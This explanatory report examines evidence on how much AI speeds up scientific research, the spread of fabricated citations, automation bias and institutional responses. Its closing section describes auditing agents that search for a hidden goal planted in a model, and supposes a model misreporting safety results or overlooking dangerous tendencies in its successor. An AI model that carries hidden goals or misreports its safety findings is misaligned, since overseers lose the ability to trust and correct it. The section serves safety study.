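For a single task, the number of hours saved is often more useful than a multiplier. T is again the hours by hand, and P, V and R are the hours of prompting and supervising, of checking, and of repair. Let q be the chance that the researcher gives up on the output and does the whole task by hand after all. On average, then,

net hours saved = T − (P + V + R + q × T)

Suppose a task takes 20 hours by hand. With a model it takes two hours of prompting, four of checking and three of repair, and one time in five the researcher then has to start again by hand. The expected total is 2 + 4 + 3 + (20 ÷ 5) = 13 hours, which saves seven hours and makes the work about 1.5 times as fast. With these figures, delegation stops saving time once the chance of having to start again reaches 55%.

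P includes the hours a researcher spends watching an agent, but not the hours it runs while the researcher does something else. Supervision can take up a growing share of the work as people use more agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic studied its own staff and found that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so a faster model would do little to speed up such a team.

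### Speeding up part of a project

Even a large net gain on some tasks may shorten the whole project only a little. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much a faster component will speed up a machine, and the same arithmetic works for research. If AI makes a share f of the project s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

multiplier for the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

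Speeding up 40% of a project tenfold makes the whole project about 1.6 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). If that 40% took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

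The 5% row resembles an example in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman adds that peer review also causes delays, since revisions can take years and journals now need months just to find reviewers.

For most researchers the share is probably much larger than 5%. In Anthropic's study of Claude sessions, data analysis, writing and developing ideas together made up about 51% of researchers' working time. If all of that work went 1.9 times faster, the average speedup OpenAI's survey respondents estimated for their tasks, research as a whole would go about 1.3 times faster. Speeding up the same work tenfold would make research about 1.8 times faster.

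The Anthropic study, led by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, also models how much AI could speed up research in different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with what AI can already do, and would rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every stage that isn't physical. The researchers present these figures as scenarios built on assumptions, not as forecasts. The assumptions about which tasks AI can do include a language model's assessments.

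Under Amdahl's law, a 15-fold gain is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up makes up less than 7% of the total. That is conceivable in statistics but not in a field that depends on growing cells or running clinical trials.

Amdahl's law can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. A chemist who can analyse data ten times faster may choose projects with more analysis and less bench work, or start a second project while an experiment runs. The law can also overestimate the speedup if faster analysis produces more candidates to test, which makes the queue for the laboratory longer.

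### What 637 scientists reported

AI seems to be speeding up research in some laboratories. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

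Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

If the seven hours are the saving before checking, and a scientist spends a quarter of them checking, she saves 5.25 hours net. In a 40-hour week, she does work that would otherwise have taken just over 45 hours, a multiplier of 1.13. If she had already subtracted checking time when she reported the seven hours, the multiplier is 1.18.

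This may be compatible with the 1.9 from OpenAI's survey, though it looks much smaller. To save seven hours a week at that rate, a scientist would have to use AI on work that used to take about 15 hours and now takes about eight. The rest of their work would take as long as before.

In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led a study of scientists. About 44% of the scientists in the study said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering it was closer to a third. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of the time AI saved them on checking, because testing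 a prediction in those fields often means running an experiment.

A longer backlog doesn't necessarily mean progress. Codreanu told Gamble that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the waiting hypotheses may be fairly obvious. The survey also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over those two years, such as cuts to a laboratory's budget.

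James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated research systems, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only some experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Experiments may therefore stay slow for some time, even if the models improve quickly.

The researchers recruited the scientists, who work in the US and the UK, through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Only about 7% of the sample used AI rarely or never. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, and Google sells the kind of tool the study is about. Google therefore has a reason to welcome a figure like seven hours a week, though it less obviously has a reason to publicise how much time its customers spend checking. The answers are also people's own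 estimates, as in OpenAI's survey.

### Counting papers

Counts of papers don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of GPT-3.5 and treated an author's first paper with those patterns as the start of their AI use. They then compared the change in these authors' output with the change for similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

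| Repository | Main fields | More preprints after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

An author who would have posted three papers in a year would post about four with a 36% increase and nearly five with a 60% increase. The analysis leaves out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

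Much of the gain probably came from help with English. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase ranged from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was between 24% and 46%, so language can't be the whole explanation.

The way the study dates adoption could exaggerate the effect. By definition, every adopter posted a paper in the month of adoption, and the more papers an author posts, the more chances the detector has to flag one. A productive period can therefore make someone look like an adopter even if AI didn't cause it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they can't tell which co-author used the model. Other errors could hide part of the effect, since authors who edit AI text heavily may be counted as non-adopters. The increase is well documented for models that are now very old, but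 how much of it AI caused is uncertain.

The number of preprints is also a poor measure of their quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The reverse was true of AI-assisted papers, and reviewers' scores at a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same pattern. Complex prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, but it no longer is when a model may have written it. Some of the additional preprints may therefore contain little that is new.

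Other output counts give much larger numbers. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times more papers. But early adopters may have larger teams or more money, so this gap doesn't measure the tools' effect. The same study found that AI adoption was associated with a nearly 5% narrower range of topics across science.

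AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* raises a more basic objection to counting papers. The number published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while scientific progress, as the essay reads the evidence, stayed constant or even slowed. If so, the bottleneck is somewhere other than the production of papers, and speeding up production further would not relieve it. Progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers, so "constant" may be too confident. Still, a 36% rise in preprints clearly doesn't mean that discoveries rose by 36%.

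### Timing the work in controlled trials

A randomised trial can directly measure how long work takes without AI, at least on average. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run the best-known trials of this kind. They cover programming rather than research in general, but writing code is a large part of many scientists' work.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the programmers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The main reason to distrust self-reported speedups is that these programmers mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

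The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
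| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results don't establish a gain on their own. METR thinks they are probably a lower limit on the gain, because the developers who would benefit most from AI increasingly avoided the trial. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

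A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a multiplier of about 1.4. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who used agents often switched to another task while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long the first one had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer a reliable way to measure by how much. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks.

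In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and value of people's work. The median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Making an extra plot in ten minutes instead of a day counts as a large speed-up, even if the plot adds little to the paper.

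METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they had its first trial in mind. If so, the answers depend partly on what respondents expect, not only on what AI does for them.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI probably speeds up research the most at AI companies, since much of their work is programming and they get new models first. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models were improving with how quickly they had improved before, rather than timing tasks.

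The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates the overall acceleration at a factor of about two. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

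The baseline matters here as much as it does for Schwartz's paper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. But the estimate would soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research itself.

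In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company as a whole could still be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the overall pace doubles if about 55% of the work gets 12 times faster and the rest stays the same. The remaining 45% might include waiting for large experiments to run, which writing code faster doesn't shorten.

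The amount of code is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research. Under a standard economic formula in which coding and everything else count equally, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives

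√8 × √1 ≈ 2.8

times as much output. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can produce. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if models write longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and it was Claude, not a second person, that checked the mathematics.

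Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR disclosed where its conclusions depended on that evidence, and says that its researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to interpret much of it. A doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic, which is a very unusual employer. A university laboratory with the same models but slower experiments should expect a smaller gain.

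### The 44% gain that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists seemed to have much better evidence from a real laboratory. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 scientists. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications.

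The paper appeared to solve most of the problems with the other evidence. The teams hadn't chosen whether to use AI, nobody had to estimate their own speed, and the paper also covered the patents and products that came from the new materials. Prominent economists praised it, and Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the findings. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and asked the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it, to stop considering it. MIT also said he was no longer at the university. It didn't publish the review, citing student privacy, so the exact findings of the review aren't public.

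The 44% figure is therefore not evidence either way about whether AI speeds up materials research. Readers who find it in an essay or forecast from before May 2025 should check whether the argument works without it.

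## What happens when answers go unchecked

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac, of the University of Toulouse, works on spotting fabricated papers. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where it had never appeared, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

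The error came from a chatbot, according to Brett Duane of Trinity College Dublin, one of the paper's authors, who is quoted in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). He said that the team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had independently verified them, but that this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", which had slipped in during drafting and didn't affect the conclusions. Cabanac reported the problem in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

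Duane's account is plausible, and a garbled reference to a real preprint is one of the milder errors. But if the team verified ChatGPT's suggestions, this one must have entered the manuscript without that check, and the reviewers and the journal missed it too. Checking the reference list in the final manuscript is therefore safer than checking the list the model first returned.

Other errors stay in print longer. A pharmaceutical journal published a paper in November 2025 that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article, and the reference was still there a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). The supposed author was a cofounder of Retraction Watch, which reports on retractions.

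### How many papers contain fabricated references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, because of typos or obscure sources, so the researchers didn't count every failure as a fabrication. They used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline:

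fabricated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before

Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of fabricated references from the rise since 2021 in the share of references with no match. If 1.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.9% had none in 2025, for example, the estimate would be 0.4%. By August 2025 the estimate had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on the social science repository SSRN. The SSRN rate is about one fabricated reference in every 50. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

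An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found far fewer. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference:

| Period | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

At the end of 2025, the audit was finding about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central works out to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, at about 51 references per paper.

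Much of this gap probably comes from what the audit left out. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) explains that the audit verified only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of all references. PubMed assigns identifiers to real papers, so an invented reference is especially likely to lack one. The higher estimate may be too high, because some of the increase isn't fabrication if authors now cite more material that databases don't list. Neither study can show that a model produced any particular reference, but both found the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024.

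Fabricated references also appear outside medicine and preprints. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In science and engineering, one paper in 435 had a fake reference in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

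Naddaf and Quill's own analysis for *Nature* covered just over 4,000 publications from 2025. A screening tool ranked them by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one publication that didn't seem to exist. If the same share (65 of about 4,000) holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 are affected. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so by hand.

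All these counts lag behind current models. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* notes that papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Papers from early 2026 therefore mostly reflect models from 2025, and the rate may fall as authors move to systems that look up their references.

### What reviewers catch

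Moderators and reviewers stop some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after editing and peer review.

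Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI built the tool that *Nature* used, gives a more favourable picture of journals. He says the tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept. That would explain both findings, because the bioRxiv comparison includes only accepted papers.

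Fabricated references are also spread thinly across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references had no match. An editor who looks for obviously fake papers will miss most of these. But a paper with one invented reference may otherwise be sound, so the reference alone is weak evidence against its results.

### How a nonexistent paper collects citations

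In late 2025, an author submitted a manuscript to a journal that Ben Williamson edits. It cited a 2021 paper by Williamson, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how he searched for the title and found a reference to a second nonexistent paper with the same name, this one dated 2022, in a different journal and with a real colleague as co-author.

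Tay (2025) found in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar listed 43 citations to a nonexistent paper. When Google Scholar finds a reference it can't match to a document, it may create a record from the reference alone. The record has no abstract and usually no link, but it has a title, authors and a citation count. A researcher who searches for the title finds the record, concludes the paper exists and cites it, which raises the count.

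Models can make the same mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It replied that the paper was real and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version recognised the fake with some prompts but not others. Searching for the exact title catches most fabricated references, but it can fail once other sources have cited the fake. The table of contents of the journal issue that supposedly published the paper is better evidence.

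AI may not have created this reference. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay thinks people may have produced it by miscopying or merging real references, though the citing papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong too. He also cites an older estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. If so, AI has sped up researchers' existing bad habit of citing papers they haven't read.

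A Swedish researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, tested how false information spreads. According to Smithsonian magazine, her team invented a disease called bixonimania in early 2024 and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. AI Central reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity were presenting it as real within months. A peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Cureus* then treated bixonimania as a newly recognised disorder and cited one of the fake preprints as its source. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026.

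### Seven missing studies in a government report

In May 2025, the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it rested on "gold-standard" science. The report cited more than 500 sources, but NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* found that seven of them didn't appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a study on teenage anxiety, but she said that neither she nor her colleagues had written it.

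Seven in 500 is only 1.4%, but some of the real studies the report cited didn't support its claims. The report cited one review to show that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review hadn't examined therapy. It also used a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

The corrections to the MAHA report changed its sources but left its argument largely untouched, so the original sources were probably not the reason for the argument. *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that the White House replaced five of the seven references with completely different sources and the other two with real studies by the same authors. A spokesperson said that the substance of the report remained the same. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) found that the corrections introduced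 new errors.

The report cited one of the missing papers to claim that doctors overprescribe steroids for 25–40% of mild asthma cases. Harold Farber, the paper's supposed author, had done similar research, but his data covered one insurance programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015. He said that applying it to the whole country in 2025 would be "a tremendous leap of faith". Replacing a fabricated reference with the nearest real paper can therefore turn an obvious error into a subtler one.

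It isn't certain that AI produced the missing studies. CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations* says *The Washington Post* found several citations that appeared to be AI-generated. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. PolitiFact counts the seven differently, as four nonexistent papers and three that the MAHA report mischaracterised.

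### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence for it warrants. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for signs of cancer and saw a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

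| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, so a supervisor who looked only at those cases couldn't have told the novices from the experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the novices, but less than half the time. That group had only five radiologists, and reading an image in a minute is different from reviewing a paper for a week. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a specialist who approves an AI answer has judged it independently.

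Errors are harder to notice when the output is fluent and specific. Naddaf and Quill examined a fabricated reference about short mental health treatments. The listed first author does work on that topic and has published with the listed co-authors, the volume fits the year, and the DOI begins like others from the same journal. In one urology paper from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, yet all matched the paper's narrow subject.

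Users with little experience in a field are less able to notice fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared arXiv papers that had unmatched references with similar papers from the same time and field. The last authors in the first group had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, where fewer people might recognise that a cited paper doesn't exist.

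By 2025, the less experienced group was publishing about as much as the others. AI may have made them more productive, but authors who publish more also have more chances to trigger the detector, as in the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues.

Deadlines and rewards for volume also discourage checking. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum argue in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* that "publish or perish" makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour. Looking up 50 references at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, and authors who skip it have seldom been penalised. When the *Lancet* audit was done, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder.

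Reviewers have even less reason to look up references. Tay writes that they concentrate on the methods and the contribution, while copy editors check the format. Each may assume that someone else has made sure the sources exist. Fake references can also appear in editors' own writing. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) describes an editorial about academic freedom by a journal's editors, who couldn't explain how the fake references had got there.

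### Learning to catch the errors

Schwartz caught Claude's wrong formula because he had spent years doing such calculations by hand. A student who delegates them from the start may never learn to recognize that kind of error. Aiken and colleagues make the same argument about literature reviews and data collection, which give researchers the familiarity they later need to judge a result.

The best evidence for this concern comes from nearby fields. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

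Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write most of the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, though, so the more curious ones might have scored better anyway.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with neither.

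| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Version with hints | 127% better | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. The hints prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A supervisor who judged students by the work they handed in would have misjudged both groups.

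AI can also teach well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard each learn one topic in an actively taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor took them through the material one step at a time, using solutions that the instructors had written. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the tests came straight after each lesson, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered later.

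These results are compatible because students could get the finished answer from the AI in the trials where it harmed learning, while the tools that avoided harm made them do the work. A doctoral student with a research agent can also get the finished answer, because the agent is designed to do the task. None of these trials lasted for years or tested the skill in question, which is finding errors in research.

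In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) expect doctoral supervision to become a partnership between student, supervisor and AI, which they think makes good supervisors more important. They offer no data on whether such partnerships work. Training lags behind use. In a 2025 survey that Aiken and colleagues cite, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

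Experts may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

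### What institutions now require

| Response | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship and disclosure rules | Very little, unless authors are honest | Undisclosed use, and errors in disclosed use |
| Limits on submissions | Unusually prolific submitters | Errors in any single paper |
| Penalties for fabricated references | References that don't exist, and leftover chatbot text | Real references that don't support the claim, and wrong analyses |
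| Human review before release | Errors that the reviewer can recognise | Errors that look right to the reviewer |

Journals and arXiv don't accept a model as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Most publishers also require authors to disclose AI use, though they differ on which uses count. These rules establish who is responsible once someone finds an error, but they don't show where the error is. A reader of the dental paper who knew that the team had used ChatGPT still wouldn't have known which reference was wrong.

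#### The two-paper limit at arXiv

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to IT之家, Thomas Dietterich of arXiv said that a few authors were submitting many weak papers, which delayed good ones by days or weeks.

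Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose only 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to tell whether the cap works, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It probably can't reduce the total much, because most researchers never post three papers in a month, but it may still help moderators if the weakest papers come from the few who do.

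#### Penalties for fabricated references

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's instructions left in the text. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the authors can appeal. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

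Conferences differ widely in how they handle fabricated references. At least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained one, according to *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), and the organisers seemed unsure what to do about them. ACL, a conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers in 2026 after software flagged references in them and experts confirmed that each one didn't exist. Their authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

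EMNLP, a related conference, has a stricter policy. GPTZero, the company that screens its submissions, says that one unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and all its authors barred from submitting in 2026 and 2027.

Such penalties need human confirmation because the software makes many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had a serious problem:

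| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Valid references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the valid references. Suppose a conference runs it on 10,000 references, 1% of which are bad. At these rates it would flag about 97 bad references and 5,020 valid ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be right. The test used just three documents, and other tools flag a smaller share of references. GPTZero's tool flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. A tool that flags fewer references gives people less to check, but it may also miss more bad ones.

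Penalties give authors a reason to spend those 100 minutes on checking, but some may just run the same software before submitting. That would remove every reference that doesn't exist without showing whether the remaining papers support the claims. Unsupported claims were the more common error in the tests of cited reports.

Resnik and Hosseini, whom Naddaf and Quill cite, would call fabricated references research misconduct only when the references serve as data, as in a systematic review, where an invented study directly changes the finding. This matters in medicine because the *Lancet* audit found a 57% higher rate of fabrication in review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines.

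#### Human review in the pharmaceutical industry

Drug companies use models to draft text for regulators, and people review it before it is sent. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told R&D World that "nothing goes directly from a transformer model to an agency". The system at Sapio Sciences, a laboratory software company, logs what the scientist, the AI and other tools each did, and the scientist signs the result.

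This is stricter than academic publishing, where an author can submit a text that nobody has read. But a signature doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the work, and neither company representative gave figures for how many errors the reviewers catch. The mammography experiment suggests that a company could find out by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct before signing.

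### AI safety research done by AI

AI companies also delegate safety research to AI systems, and an unchecked answer can do more damage there than in most fields. If a model wrongly reports that a training method makes its successor more honest, the company may use the method. If the model overlooks a dangerous tendency in the successor, the company may release a successor it would otherwise have held back. The successor may then help with the next round of research, including the search for its own faults.

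Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested whether agents based on Claude could discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The researchers could score these answers with confidence because they had planted the goal themselves.

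An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden goal, and that the pooled audit finds it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is still

(0.2 × 0.58) / (0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

down from 20%. Newer agents may well do better, but the calculation needs a measured detection rate, and a fault that arises by itself may be harder to find than a planted one.

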